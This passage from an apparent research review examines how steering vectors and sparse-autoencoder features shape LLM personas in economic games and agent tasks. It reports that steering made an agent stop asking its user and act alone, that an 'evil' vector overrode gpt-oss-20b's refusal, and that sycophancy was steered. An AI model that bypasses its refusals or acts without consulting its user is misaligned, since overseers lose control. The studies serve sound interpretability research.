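Ma tested 61 values of α, from −30 to 30, at each of 31 layers, and ran a separate set of 1,000 games for each of the 1,891 combinations. The outcome was the female coefficient, which measures how much a female persona raises the log-odds of giving anything.

Without steering, this coefficient was 0.211 (95% interval −0.153 to 0.575), which would raise the chance of giving from 60% to about 65%. The interval includes zero, so the baseline games did not establish that gender had any effect.

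With steering, the coefficient was statistically significant in 320 of the 1,891 sets (17%). It was positive in 315 of these, with values between 0.32 and 0.66. But it was often positive when α was negative, and across all the sets it had almost no correlation with α (absolute value below 0.05). Ma suggests that the model's internal representations interact in ways the method doesn't fully capture.

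A simpler explanation is that the injections did very little. If the true coefficient were about 0.2 in every set, random sampling alone would make the estimate significant in roughly a fifth of them, and nearly always positive. The number of games with correct arithmetic supports this explanation, averaging 615 per set with a standard deviation of 15.3. If every game had a 61.5% chance of correct arithmetic, whatever the layer and strength of the injection, the standard deviation would be 15.4. These are rough calculations from the published figures, not analyses in the paper.

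The baseline result fits less well: only 571 games were correct, almost three standard deviations below the average with steering. Ma suggests that the injection nudges the model towards a clearer decision, which helps it follow the format and do the arithmetic. But that benefit should depend on the layer and the size of the injection, and the results vary no more than expected by chance. Some other difference between the baseline and the later runs might be responsible. If the 61 values of α were whole numbers, 31 of the sets had an α of zero, so no steering. Comparing those sets with the others would be a simple test of this.

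The female coefficient also doesn't suit the intervention, because it measures the gap in giving between male and female agents. Each injection adds the same vector to both groups, which in Ma's own linear approximation changes their giving by the same amount. The coefficient should therefore not change, even if the injection makes every agent more generous.

Ma proposes that researchers could pick the combination of layer and strength that produces the effect they want. Among 1,891 noisy results, some will match almost any target by chance, so researchers would need to test the chosen setting on a new set of games.

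### Whether the injection is specific to gender

In the published article, Ma claims that the manipulation "remains specific to" the chosen variable because it uses the projection, and that it does not push the activations in directions aligned with other variables, such as age. The formula implies otherwise, because every projection is a multiple of the same decision vector.

In the two-number example, removing gender (2, 1) from age (1, 0) leaves (0.2, −0.4), and projecting that onto the decision vector gives (−0.12, −0.16). This is −0.25 times the gender projection, (0.48, 0.64). Injecting gender with α = 1 therefore adds the same numbers as injecting age with α = −4, so the model must respond the same way to both. At any one layer, the injected vectors for different variables can differ only in sign and size.

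The projection can also bring back overlap that had been removed. The gender vector (0, 1) had no component along the age vector, but its projection (0.48, 0.64) has a component of 0.48 along it. The projection discards (−0.48, 0.36), the part of the gender vector that differs from a general push towards giving.

This objection follows from the formula and does not depend on the results. Ma responds with an "orthogonality analysis" that describes the injected vectors as orthogonal (at right angles), although the formula makes them parallel. Ma also reports that in 284 of the 320 significant cases, the injection significantly affected only the female coefficient. This is weak evidence of specificity, because the other coefficients would also stay the same if the injections had little effect.

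A better test would inject the whole gender vector after removing its overlap with the other variables. If the vector represents gender, adding it to a male agent should make that agent play like a female one under each version of the rules. The test would also require a model whose giving clearly depends on gender, since otherwise there would be no effect to reproduce.

### Steering altruism

Steering towards a trait closely related to the choice has much clearer effects. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) used the difference-of-means method to calculate an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B. They used answers to 50 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as charity and helping coworkers, given under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. They added the vector at layer 20 of 28. Izawa and colleagues found that trait directions in this model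 stayed nearly constant after that layer.

The agent then played six games. Four were the dictator game, the trust game, the ultimatum game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The other two were a fishing game, in which the stock collapses if two players together take more than 100 fish, and an apology game, in which the agent has caused the other player to lose $100 and decides how much to pay back.

In the dictator game, the agent gave an average of $15 out of $100 without steering and $55 with a steering coefficient of 3. An agent that only disliked inequality would give no more than $50, so the steering vector did more than strengthen a preference for equal splits.

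Steering away from altruism had weaker effects. Choices became slightly more selfish down to a coefficient of −2, but at more negative coefficients the agent offered more money in the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism inside the model. Results with prompts give this some support, since instructions to be altruistic moved the activations along the altruism vector, but instructions to be selfish left them close to where they were with no instruction.

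Sun and Zhang point out that the agent may also have been fairly selfish already. A model that gives only $15 has little room to give less, whereas most of the models in Palmer's study started from equal splits. This would explain why negative steering had little effect, but not why it eventually increased the offers. Those increases may be a side effect of strong steering damaging the model's output. At extreme coefficients, the model's reasoning sometimes contradicted its final choice, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

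### Stated reasons and actual choices

The altruism vector changed both what the agent gave and how it explained itself. In the dictator game, the word "utility" appeared 0.2 times per answer without steering, 1.5 times at a coefficient of −3 and 0.02 times at +3. "Kind" appeared 1.1 times per answer at +3 and almost never otherwise.

Reasons and choices didn't always change by similar amounts. In the apology game, raising the coefficient from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism score that GPT-4.1-mini gave the answers, but the payment rose by only 50%. A persona study that scored only the text would have greatly overstated the change in behaviour.

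In trust games against a player who had previously returned nothing, stronger steering with a forgiveness vector made the agent's answers sound more forgiving, but the agent sent less money. The steered agent wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent around $30 as a cautious first step. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and mention the possible gains from investing.

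Sending $30 could reflect caution, since a person who forgives a betrayal may still be careful the next time. The costly punishment game is better evidence. The other player has taken $15 too much, and the agent can pay $5 to make them lose $15. Steering towards forgiveness made the agent's choices less forgiving in this game too. Caution explains this result less easily, because punishing costs money and the game is played only once, so punishing brings no later benefit. The same reversal occurred when the agent chose between two partners, but this is weaker evidence because the unreliable partner had cheated other players, not the agent.

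The way Sun and Zhang built the vectors may explain the gap. They averaged activations over every token of answers to moral dilemmas. Most of those tokens express attitudes and reasons, so the vectors could capture how forgiving people talk better than what they do with money. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers used to build the vectors and also judged the steered answers, so the method may favour whatever that model rates as forgiving. Sun and Zhang acknowledge this circularity. Building a vector from the choices themselves, for example by comparing agents that punished with agents that did not, would show whether the wording of the answers causes the gap.

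### Expectations about the other player

In some games, an agent's choice also depends on what it expects others to do. An investor in a trust game might send $60 out of generosity or because it expects a good return. A persona prompt could change the investor's generosity or its expectations, and researchers can't tell which from the amount alone.

Sun and Zhang therefore made separate vectors for expecting others to be altruistic or forgiving. They tested these vectors by reversing the roles in their games, so that the agent predicted how much the other player would give it. The expectation vectors changed these predictions more than the original altruism and forgiveness vectors did, and more consistently in the intended direction.

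This suggests that the model partly separates "I am altruistic" from "others are altruistic". Beckmann and Butlin raised the idea, after their experiment on the Assistant persona, that a model uses the same direction for its own character and the user's, and this result complicates that idea. But the expectation vectors came from text about predicting other people, so they may have worked better on predictions only because the task was similar. The case for two representations would be stronger if the expectation vectors also had less effect than the original ones on the agent's own gifts.

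### Personality features and wider social tasks

Economic games measure a narrow range of behaviour. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) tested whether intervening on a personality trait also affects broader social tasks. The study examined the Big Five, psychology's standard set of personality dimensions, in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

For each trait, a language model wrote 500 pairs of contrasting reactions to the same situations. For example, one person comforts a friend after a break-up, while another focuses on practical matters. The researchers looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were active much more often on one kind of reaction, tested these candidates by steering with them, and selected one per trait whose effects matched the trait. They also paraphrased all the pairs to check whether the features depended on particular words. After paraphrasing,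 the number of conscientious reactions on which the conscientiousness feature was active went from 347 to 349, and the number of other reactions fell from 31 to 20.

They then asked the model for advice on everyday situations, with options that reflected high or low levels of a trait. Strengthening the extraversion feature raised the share of extraverted choices from 45% to 66%, and weakening it lowered the share to 40%. Persona prompts for high and low extraversion produced 57% and 21%, so prompting was better than steering at making the model introverted. For openness, the prompts produced 62% and 40%, while the feature hardly changed the unsteered share of 52%. For neuroticism, the feature raised the share from 21% to 44%, and the prompt raised it only to 22%.

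Difference-of-means vectors sometimes disrupted the answers. The neuroticism vector raised the share of neurotic choices to 93%, but only 14% of the answers were usable. In one answer, the model kept repeating that it felt stuck. The comparison with features favours the features, because the researchers had selected them for steering well. They added the difference-of-means vectors at the layers chosen for the features and at a fixed strength, so other settings might have worked better.

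The same features also changed accuracy on SocialEval, a test of interpersonal abilities based on social scripts:

| Feature | Ability | Weakened | No steering | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Anger management | 29% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeableness | Detail management | 54% | 50% | 37% |
| Conscientiousness | Responsibility management | 45% | 57% | 62% |
| Conscientiousness | Ethical competence | 44% | 46% | 62% |
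| Extraversion | Expressive skill | 41% | 45% | 52% |
| Extraversion | Goal regulation | 45% | 39% | 29% |
| Neuroticism | Confidence regulation | 57% | 52% | 41% |
| Openness | Adaptability | 49% | 61% | 63% |
| Openness | Rule following | 58% | 56% | 49% |

Zhang, Wang and Su argue that these gains and losses match research on human personality, and many of them do. The mixture is evidence that steering doesn't simply make the model worse at everything. It also suggests that the features affect more than the model's answers to the advice questions.

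However, the match is less complete than the summary suggests. Making the model more agreeable did not improve its anger management. The difference came entirely from the drop when the researchers weakened the feature. Strengthening extraversion lowered conversational skill from 59% to 54% and teamwork from 61% to 57%, although extraverts might be expected to be good at both. It also lowered ethical competence, which has no obvious connection with being outgoing, from 46% to 36%.

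Some changes rest on very few questions. Strengthening extraversion raised artistic skill from 62% to 77%, which implies a change from 8 to 10 correct answers out of 13. The published tables also list a different set of abilities for each trait. With so many abilities, some changes will fit what psychologists know about a trait by chance. Researchers could measure how much of the pattern is specific to personality by predicting the direction of every change in advance and repeating the test with random features of the same strength.

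None of these tasks involved dividing money, so the agreeableness feature might not affect gifts. Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that steering effects carry over between games. A vector they derived from dictator games raised average investment in a trust game from 16.4% to 43.2%, although a higher expectation of repayment could have contributed.

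## Sparse-autoencoder features behind persona behaviour

A trait direction for altruism can also encode unrelated qualities such as tone. Sparse autoencoders can separate these into features that researchers can label, patch or strengthen, individually or in groups.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train an SAE on activations from one layer of a finished language model, without changing the model itself. The SAE encodes an activation h as a list of feature strengths f, then decodes these strengths into an approximate copy ĥ:

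f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training determines the W matrices and the b vectors, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, give the standard training loss:

loss = (length of h − ĥ)² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

The squared length penalises an inaccurate copy, and the sum penalises using many features. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can copy the activation exactly with strengths of 3, 4 and 0, or 0, 0 and 5. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single feature. If (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for selfishness, the SAE represents the activation as selfishness with a strength of 5. The penalty also makes the SAE slightly underestimate strengths, because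 4.95 gives a lower loss than 5.

*LangFIR* (2026) describes two other ways to keep most strengths at zero. A Top-K SAE keeps only the K largest strengths for each activation, and a JumpReLU SAE sets any strength below a learned threshold to zero.

An SAE's dictionary usually has far more features than an activation has dimensions. The SAEs in the altruism study have 64 times as many, or 262,144 features per layer in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers can't read through them all, so they need a way to find the few that matter for a persona.

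### Finding, labelling and changing a feature

Researchers usually look for persona features by contrasting examples. Zhang, Wang and Su, for instance, compare reactions from opposite ends of a personality trait. Others subtract the activations for one prompt from those for another and look for features whose directions match the difference.

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* used features from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. The company Goodfire used Claude to label them from tokens and their contexts. Goodfire also removed the 3.5% of features it considered socially harmful, which could be a problem for anyone simulating hostile characters. The logit lens provides another kind of label by multiplying a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to show which tokens the feature promotes.

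For a single feature with direction d, patching and steering take these forms:

patching: h → h + (new strength − old strength) × d

steering: h → h + α × m × d

The new strength comes from another run, and m is the feature's highest recorded strength. Zhang, Wang and Su used α = 5, so they pushed the model along a feature's direction by five times m.

A feature's label can be misleading about what steering the feature will do. The full title of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a label that "names an activation regime rather than a causal axis". For example, one feature in Zhang, Wang and Su's study was active on 88% of conscientious reactions and 10% of careless ones, yet changing α from −5 to 5 hardly altered the model's answers. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that when researchers label the features differently, SAEs steer much better than an earlier benchmark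 suggested.

Checking steering effects is also difficult. Zhang, Wang and Su had a language model and three psychologists judge 723 candidate features. The model accepted 286. The psychologists accepted 138, including just over a third (103) of those the model accepted.

**Words and punctuation.** Zhang, Wang and Su also recorded where in a sentence each personality feature was most active. The agreeableness feature was often strongest on words such as "gently" and "empathy", and the extraversion feature on words such as "energy" and "enthusiasm". Both were also active on commas, full stops and "and". Full stops accounted for 86% of the conscientiousness feature's top activations.

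This feature was rarely active on careless reactions, which also end in full stops, so it doesn't simply detect full stops. The model may collect information about a sentence's meaning at its end, where the feature becomes active. Patching only the trait words in a persona prompt would miss a feature like this.

### Features that separate selfish and generous agents

Zhang and colleagues used SAEs to look for the features behind the gap between generous and selfish agents in the money game. In the October 2026 version of their paper, the model gave an average of 46.4% with a neutral prompt, 49.1% as the generous agent and 22.1% as the selfish one. The selfish prompt lowered giving by 24.3 points from neutral, which is 90% of the gap between the two personas. The features that separate these prompts may therefore have more to do with how the model becomes selfish than with why it is generous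 by default.

For each layer, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the activations at the last token of the two prompts and scored every feature by its overlap with the difference:

δ = h(generous) − h(selfish)

score = δ · d

They repeated this with eight variations of the prompts, which changed the amount of money, replaced the adjectives with "prosocial" or "egoistic", or reworded the task. For each pair of prompts, they shortlisted up to 1,000 active features in each layer with the largest positive or negative scores. They kept only features that were on all nine shortlists and whose score always had the same sign, then selected the 2,048 with the largest average scores, or 0.024% of the features in the model's 32 layers. Most were in the middle layers, with a peak around layer 20.

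The repeated tests make it less likely that a feature depends on one particular adjective or amount. But the score measures overlap between directions rather than changes in a feature's strength. In the example with three directions, if the persona changed only the strength of (0.6, 0.8), the feature (0, 1) would still score 80% as highly. Its own strength could be identical under both prompts, in which case patching it would do nothing. Far fewer than 2,048 features may therefore account for the difference between the personas.

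**System 1 and System 2.** Psychologists use these terms for fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Zhang and colleagues borrowed them to sort the features by the kinds of questions on which they were active. They used 90 questions about common misconceptions, stereotypes and the sentiment of film reviews as System 1 tasks, and 90 questions that needed arithmetic or several steps of reasoning as System 2 tasks. Each feature received a score:

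D = (active System 2 questions − active System 1 questions) / (all active questions)

A feature active on 40 reasoning questions and 10 of the others has a D of 0.6. After excluding rarely active features, the researchers labelled the top third System 2 (328 features) and the bottom third System 1 (327 features).

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are operational. The labels describe which benchmark questions activate a feature and do not establish that the model has two ways of thinking. For example, a feature for writing numbers would probably be labelled System 2 because arithmetic questions activate it.

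### Patching the selfish features

Zhang and colleagues then kept the generous prompt and replaced groups of features with their values from the selfish run.

| Features replaced | Fall in the average gift |
|---|---|
| System 2 | 10.3 percentage points |
| System 1 | 1.0 |
| Random unclassified features, same number | 0.6 |

The System 2 features reproduce 10.3 points of the 27-point difference between the personas, a normalised effect of 0.38. Putting generous values into the selfish run had similar effects in the opposite direction. Replacing all 655 classified features changed giving nearly as much as replacing all 2,048 features, while replacing the 1,393 unclassified features together had little effect.

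This is good evidence that some of the selected features influence the gift, but weaker evidence that deliberation does. System 2 features were more common in layers 21 to 26 and System 1 features in layers 13 to 20. After an early patch, later layers can still pick up the persona's influence from the rest of the prompt, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect depth. The random features are also a weak baseline because they come from a group that had little effect even as a whole. A stricter test would compare features from the same layers whose strengths differ by the same amount between the two prompts.

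The tokens that the features promote suggest another explanation. Zhang and colleagues classed a feature as self-interested if its ten most promoted tokens included words such as "zero", "minimal" or "small", and as fairness-related if they included words such as "split", "half" or "50". Patching these features changed giving substantially, while patching features that promoted emotional words such as "hate" or "exciting" had little effect.

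A feature that promotes "0" or "50" may belong to the last stage of writing the answer. If so, patching it shows how a low number reaches the output, but not how "selfish" led the model to choose a low number. Zhang and colleagues also found that 90% of the emotional features were negative, and suggest that the model's representations may relate more to avoiding guilt than to enjoying generosity. The patching results give this idea little support, since the emotional features hardly affected the gifts.

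### One vector in several games

Patching requires a matching run with another persona. To change an agent without one, Zhang and colleagues built a steering vector for each layer from the 655 classified features:

v = Σ (strength in the generous run − strength in the selfish run) × d

If the sum included every feature, v would equal the difference between the SAE's reconstructions of the two activations. So v is a filtered version of an ordinary difference vector, and comparing steering with the two vectors would show how much the SAE improves it.

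With the neutral prompt, adding the vector moved gifts towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. Sun and Zhang found almost the opposite pattern in Qwen, probably because its gifts were much smaller to begin with. Llama already gave nearly half, so it could give only a little more without exceeding an equal split.

In the trust game, adding this vector raised average investment from 16.4% to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered investment to 2.8%. Adding the vector also raised contributions to a shared fund, offers in the ultimatum game, and the smallest offer the agent would accept from another player, while subtracting it lowered all three. A purely generous agent would have no reason to demand more, so the vector looks more like a preference for fair splits than concern for the other player.

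In all these games, the generous or fair choice is also the larger number. To check that the vector did not simply change numerical answers, Zhang and colleagues applied it to three short puzzles, such as finding the price of a ball that costs $10 less than a bat. The answers hardly changed. However, each puzzle has one correct answer, and a vector that shifts a free choice between amounts might be too weak to change an answer the model is confident about. A more direct test would be to ask the agent how much it wants to keep. If the vector represents fairness, adding it should lower that number.

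### Acting independently or asking the user

Agents that use tools face choices that don't arise in economic games, such as whether to search for an answer or ask the user for it. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) looked for five traits that affect these choices: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks and deference.

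The model was Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. Unlike the Llama models, it uses ordinary attention in only one layer in four. The other layers are GatedDeltaNet layers, which compress the text so far into a running state and update that state at every token.

Yap wrote 1,520 pairs of prompts that encouraged or discouraged a trait and encoded the model's activations with an SAE. For each trait, a linear probe learned to tell the two versions apart by giving each feature a weight w. Passing these weights through the decoder turned them into a steering vector:

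v = W_dec w

Changing feature strengths inside the SAE would have been less precise, because a Top-K SAE discards small changes to features that are not among the K strongest. In *Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing with Contrastive SAE for Role-Playing LLMs*, Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026) also trained vectors on SAE features and decoded them, but had the model choose the personality vectors most relevant to each question.

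Yap then gave the agent 50 tasks in each of 36 conditions. The agent could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user questions. The table shows the conditions in which steering made the agent take other actions instead of asking questions. In the deference condition, Yap added the vector only while the model read the prompt.

| Vector | Tool calls in 50 tasks | Asking the user | Searching the web | Running code |
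|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Autonomy, α = 2 | 111 | 5% | 44% | 48% |
| Tool use, α = 3 | 213 | 6% | 88% | 5% |
| Deference, α = 2 | 87 | 16% | 63% | 15% |

Yap expected five separate traits but concluded that all five vectors mainly changed one disposition, whether the agent acts independently or defers to the user. The vectors still led to different types of action, such as much more code with the autonomy vector and repeated web searches with the tool-use vector. If persona prompts work in the same way, an "independent" agent and a "persistent" one might differ less than their descriptions suggest.

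The evidence for a single disposition is weaker than it seems. Yap counted an agent as autonomous if it asked the user nothing, even if it also took no action. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on this measure, but they mostly stopped the agent from asking without making it act. In the best condition for the risk vector, the agent used no tool in 70% of tasks, compared with 38% without steering. So only three of the five vectors clearly made the agent more active.

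Adding the deference vector made the agent ask the user questions less often, which the behavioural measure counted as less deference. But Yap's deference prompts encouraged following instructions literally and not challenging them, and an agent that does exactly what it is told may have no reason to ask. The vector might therefore represent the trait in the prompts well and still appear to reduce deference on this measure.

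Most of the vectors pushed the activations in nearly perpendicular directions. Yap suggests that different internal changes can lead to the same behaviour. Strong steering in any direction might also disrupt the agent's habit of asking. At α = 3, the tool-use vector was 12.8 times the typical size of the activations Yap added it to. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help distinguish these explanations, but Yap steered only with trait vectors.

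### A probe that predicts without controlling

The probes for tool use and risk came from the same SAE at layer 21 and were almost equally accurate (R² of 0.792 and 0.795), but their directions were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity of −0.017). Adding the tool-use vector made the agent use more tools, while adding the risk vector only suppressed the agent's usual behaviour. A probe can therefore be accurate even if its direction is of little use for steering.

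The accuracy figures measure how well the probes identified the prompt version, not how well they predicted the agent's later actions. A prompt about taking risks can leave a clear trace in the activations even if the model does not use that trace to choose a tool.

Yap calls the risk direction causally inert, which somewhat overstates the results. The risk vector slightly raised the share of tool calls that ran code or wrote files, although this effect might not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. A failure to steer also doesn't prove that a direction is unused, because the vector may have been too strong or combined with something that disrupted the output. Removing the direction while the agent followed a risk-taking prompt would test its role more directly.

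The increase in tool use was also uneven. The average number of actions other than asking rose from 0.30 to 4.00 per task, but the standardised effect was only 0.39. This implies a standard deviation of roughly nine actions, so a few tasks with very many web searches probably produced most of the increase.

### Steering while the model reads the prompt

Yap also compared adding the autonomy vector at different times. With α = 2, the effect on actions other than asking was:

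| When Yap added the vector | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Only while the model read the prompt | 0.61 |
| Only while it wrote | 0.02 |
| Throughout | 1.01 |

Yap concludes that processing the prompt determines whether the model asks or acts, and that the GatedDeltaNet layers carry the result forward in their running state. The deference results fit this explanation, since steering only during the prompt worked about as well as steering throughout.

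This finding applies to one model with a hybrid of GatedDeltaNet and attention layers. Yap tested writing-only steering for autonomy alone and did not compare the model with a standard transformer, so the running state may not be the cause. Attention can also carry information forward from earlier text, as it did in Beckmann and Butlin's experiment on how Qwen described itself.

Steering during writing may add to the effect of steering the prompt, since the effect was larger when Yap steered throughout. But with only 50 tasks per condition, the difference between 0.61 and 1.01 could be due to chance. Researchers studying persona prompts should measure activations both while the model reads the persona and while it writes the answer.

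### Assistant features in other personas

Role-play personas share a core of features with the Assistant that story characters lack. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues found this core in Gemma-3-4B-IT. The model answered emotional messages as the default Assistant or as one of four personas: Jamy the janitor, Jane the English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy. In a third setting, it wrote stories about characters with strong emotions.

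The researchers recorded SAE features at layers 9, 17 and 22 of 34, at the tokens between the user's turn and the model's and at the words "you" and "I". They kept features that were common and differed between the settings. For features at the tokens between turns, they also checked that the features still appeared when the instruction was reworded, such as by replacing "You are" with "Respond as". This reduced tens of thousands of features to 108, 225 and 196 at the three layers. They then strengthened and weakened each feature to see what it did.

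The table shows the number of these features that pairs of settings shared. Danilov and colleagues counted a feature as present in a setting if its average activation there was at least half its highest average in any setting.

| Shared by | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and role-play | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Assistant and story | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Some of the shared features produced typical Assistant behaviour. Strengthening one made characters comfort the user and validate their feelings, and this feature was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and all four personas. Strengthening another made characters describe themselves as artificial, and this feature was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the persona. Even a feature specific to being Google's Gemma model was sometimes active while the model played a janitor or a dog. With one exception,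 features for the Assistant's traits and identity were active in no more than 2.2% of story samples.

The personas became more distinct in later layers. The Assistant and all four personas shared 24 features at layer 9, 20 at layer 17 and 9 at layer 22. Features for tone became common at layer 17, giving Poppy a childlike voice and the robot an analytical one. Features for subjects associated with each character were most common at layer 22. This fits the results of Cintas and colleagues.

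Jane had the most in common with the Assistant in tone and subject. At layer 22, the two shared about twice as many of these features as expected by chance, while the robot and the Assistant shared only 0.37 times as many. But the features for the Assistant's traits and identity were strongest in the robot. Two personas can therefore resemble the Assistant in different ways, which a single position on the Assistant Axis would not show.

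A replication on Llama-3.1-8B with different SAEs gave similar results. At the three layers tested, the Assistant shared 45, 27 and 34 features with the role-play personas but only 0, 2 and 4 with the story characters. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be specific to Gemma or its SAEs.

The comparison with stories has a weakness, though, because the Assistant and the personas answered a user who had expressed an emotion, while the story prompts asked for a narrative. A feature for comforting the user is unlikely to be active when no user needs comforting. Some features may therefore be missing from the stories because there was no conversation, not because story characters differ from role-play personas. A fairer comparison would have the same character answer the same message, once in role-play and once as dialogue in a story.

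Only 15 features across the three layers clearly made the model behave more like the Assistant, and their labels depend on the judgement of a language model and the researchers. The labels have some support, because none of the 150 random directions tested made characters behave like the Assistant, though many also changed the output consistently.

### From detached narrator to immersed character

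Danilov and colleagues also found features that affect how deeply the model plays a role. They call this Immersive Simulation Mode. Strengthening these features made the model speak vividly as the character. Weakening them made it sound like an assistant describing the character or trying to play it.

One such feature at layer 9 was active in only 4% of Assistant samples but in nearly all samples for Jamy, the robot, Poppy and the stories. It was active in 45% of samples for Jane, whose manner was closest to the Assistant's. This may be an internal basis for Beckmann and Butlin's distinction between shallow roles and deeper personas, although the depth of a role seems to be a matter of degree.

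The default Assistant sometimes entered this mode without a persona prompt. The feature was active in 23% of samples from one group of messages about stress and 16% from one about anger, and the model sometimes added stage directions or theatrical language to its answers. In a small experiment with 12 emotional conversations, Gemma entered the mode immediately and stayed in it. A similar feature in Llama started at zero and reached its usual role-play level by the fourth turn, but stayed close to zero in 12 neutral conversations.

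The message an agent receives can thus activate some of the same features as an assigned role. In a simulation, two agents with the same persona prompt could play the persona with different depth because one has just read an angry message. But these experiments measured short emotional replies, so they don't establish whether immersion also changes how much money an agent gives or which tool it uses.

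## Tests of how far steering results can be trusted

Steering with a direction shows what that direction can cause, but it doesn't show that a persona prompt works through the same direction. For example, gpt-oss-20b refused a prompt to be evil. Zeng and colleagues then took an evil vector from a fine-tuned version of the model and added it to the original, which began to give evil answers, though some refusals remained in its written reasoning. The direction can therefore make this model evil, but the prompt didn't push the model far enough along it, if at all.

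In the money game, three more results would be needed to link a direction to the word "selfish". First, the prompt should move activations along that direction at the positions where the agent chooses an amount. Second, undoing that movement while keeping the prompt should weaken the prompt's effect. Third, changing the activations by the same amount in random directions should not weaken it.

If u is the direction scaled to length 1 and h₀ is the activation at the same position under a neutral prompt, this formula undoes the movement:

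h → h − [(h − h₀) · u] u

Suppose the agent keeps the money with a probability of 0.20 under the neutral prompt and 0.70 under the selfish one. If undoing the selfish prompt's movement along this direction lowers 0.70 to 0.35, then 70% of the prompt's effect depends on the direction. If equally large changes in random directions lower it only to 0.68, the size of the change can't explain the drop to 0.35.

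Few steering studies report all three results, and some report evidence against prompts and steering working through the same mechanism. In Sun and Zhang's games, instructions to be selfish hardly moved activations along the altruism vector, so any effect of those instructions probably came from something else.

### What a prompt does to activations

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured the changes that prompts make. They had a model answer under an instruction such as one to flatter the user, then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction. Subtracting the activations gives the prompt's effect at each token:

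Δ(i) = activation at token i with the instruction − activation at token i without it

The instruction changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, so it can't reproduce this pattern at the layer where researchers add it. To measure the mismatch, Heyman and Vandeputte used a relative error:

error = length of (Δ from the prompt − Δ from steering) / length of (Δ from the prompt)

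An error of 1 means that steering matches the prompt's effect no better than doing nothing. If the prompt shifts one token by 4 units and another by 0.2, and steering shifts both by 2 in the same direction, the errors are 0.5 and 9. On Llama-3.2-3B, steering at a single layer gave an average error above 1 at that layer, although tokens that the prompt barely changes may account for much of this. The error fell below 1 in later layers. Steering may therefore act differently from the prompt at first, then work partly through the same computation in later layers.

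The researchers also trained a method that adds a vector at every layer, with a different strength for each token. From layer 10 onwards, the activations it produced were closer to those from the original instruction than were the activations from other instructions for the same trait. These other instructions are a useful standard, because researchers can't reasonably demand that steering match a prompt more closely than a paraphrase does.

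An exact match between activations is too strict a standard for judging whether steering and prompting work in the same way. Mishra and colleagues prove that almost no steered activation matches one produced by a prompt, but their proof builds on an earlier result that any two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. The same standard would therefore imply that the prompts "You are selfish" and "You are a selfish person" work in different ways.

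Mishra and colleagues steered models with an evil persona vector, then searched for tokens that would reproduce the steered activations. The closest matches usually spelled out the original question, which the models answered normally. But the search covered only prompts of the same length as the original, so it could not have found a persona description placed before the question.

### Steering compared with prompting

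In January 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of making a model include a concept, such as baseball, in its answers. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for fluency and for following the user's instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/fluency + 1/instruction)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give a combined score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes it zero. A steered answer that mentions baseball but doesn't address the question therefore scores zero. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 1.075, a difference-of-means vector 0.322 and SAE features 0.191.

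The May 2026 reply, *Steering LLMs?*, attributes much of the SAE result to poor labels. It labels features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. A feature gets the label "baseball" if it is active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag, but not in other posts. The researchers kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each feature separately.

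At several of the sites, these features scored about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights, but prompting still scored higher. Most of the gap in the concept score closed, so the features must have lost points mainly on fluency or following the instruction.

Better labels only partly explain the result. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their old labels, so the method partly works by picking features that are easy to steer with. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because LoRA's score came from the original benchmark. Prompting scored higher with the new, simpler labels, and LoRA might have too.

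Some trained methods have since overtaken prompting on AxBench. The method that Heyman and Vandeputte developed scored 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B. They also compared methods on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which are closer to personas than baseball is. The table shows average trait scores out of 100, with each method adjusted so that its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
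|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained, strength varies by token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained, strength varies by token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Most of the persona studies use difference-of-means vectors, which produced less than half the trait score that prompting did at the same coherence. Such a vector may still represent part of what the prompt does, but it leaves much of the prompt's effect unexplained.

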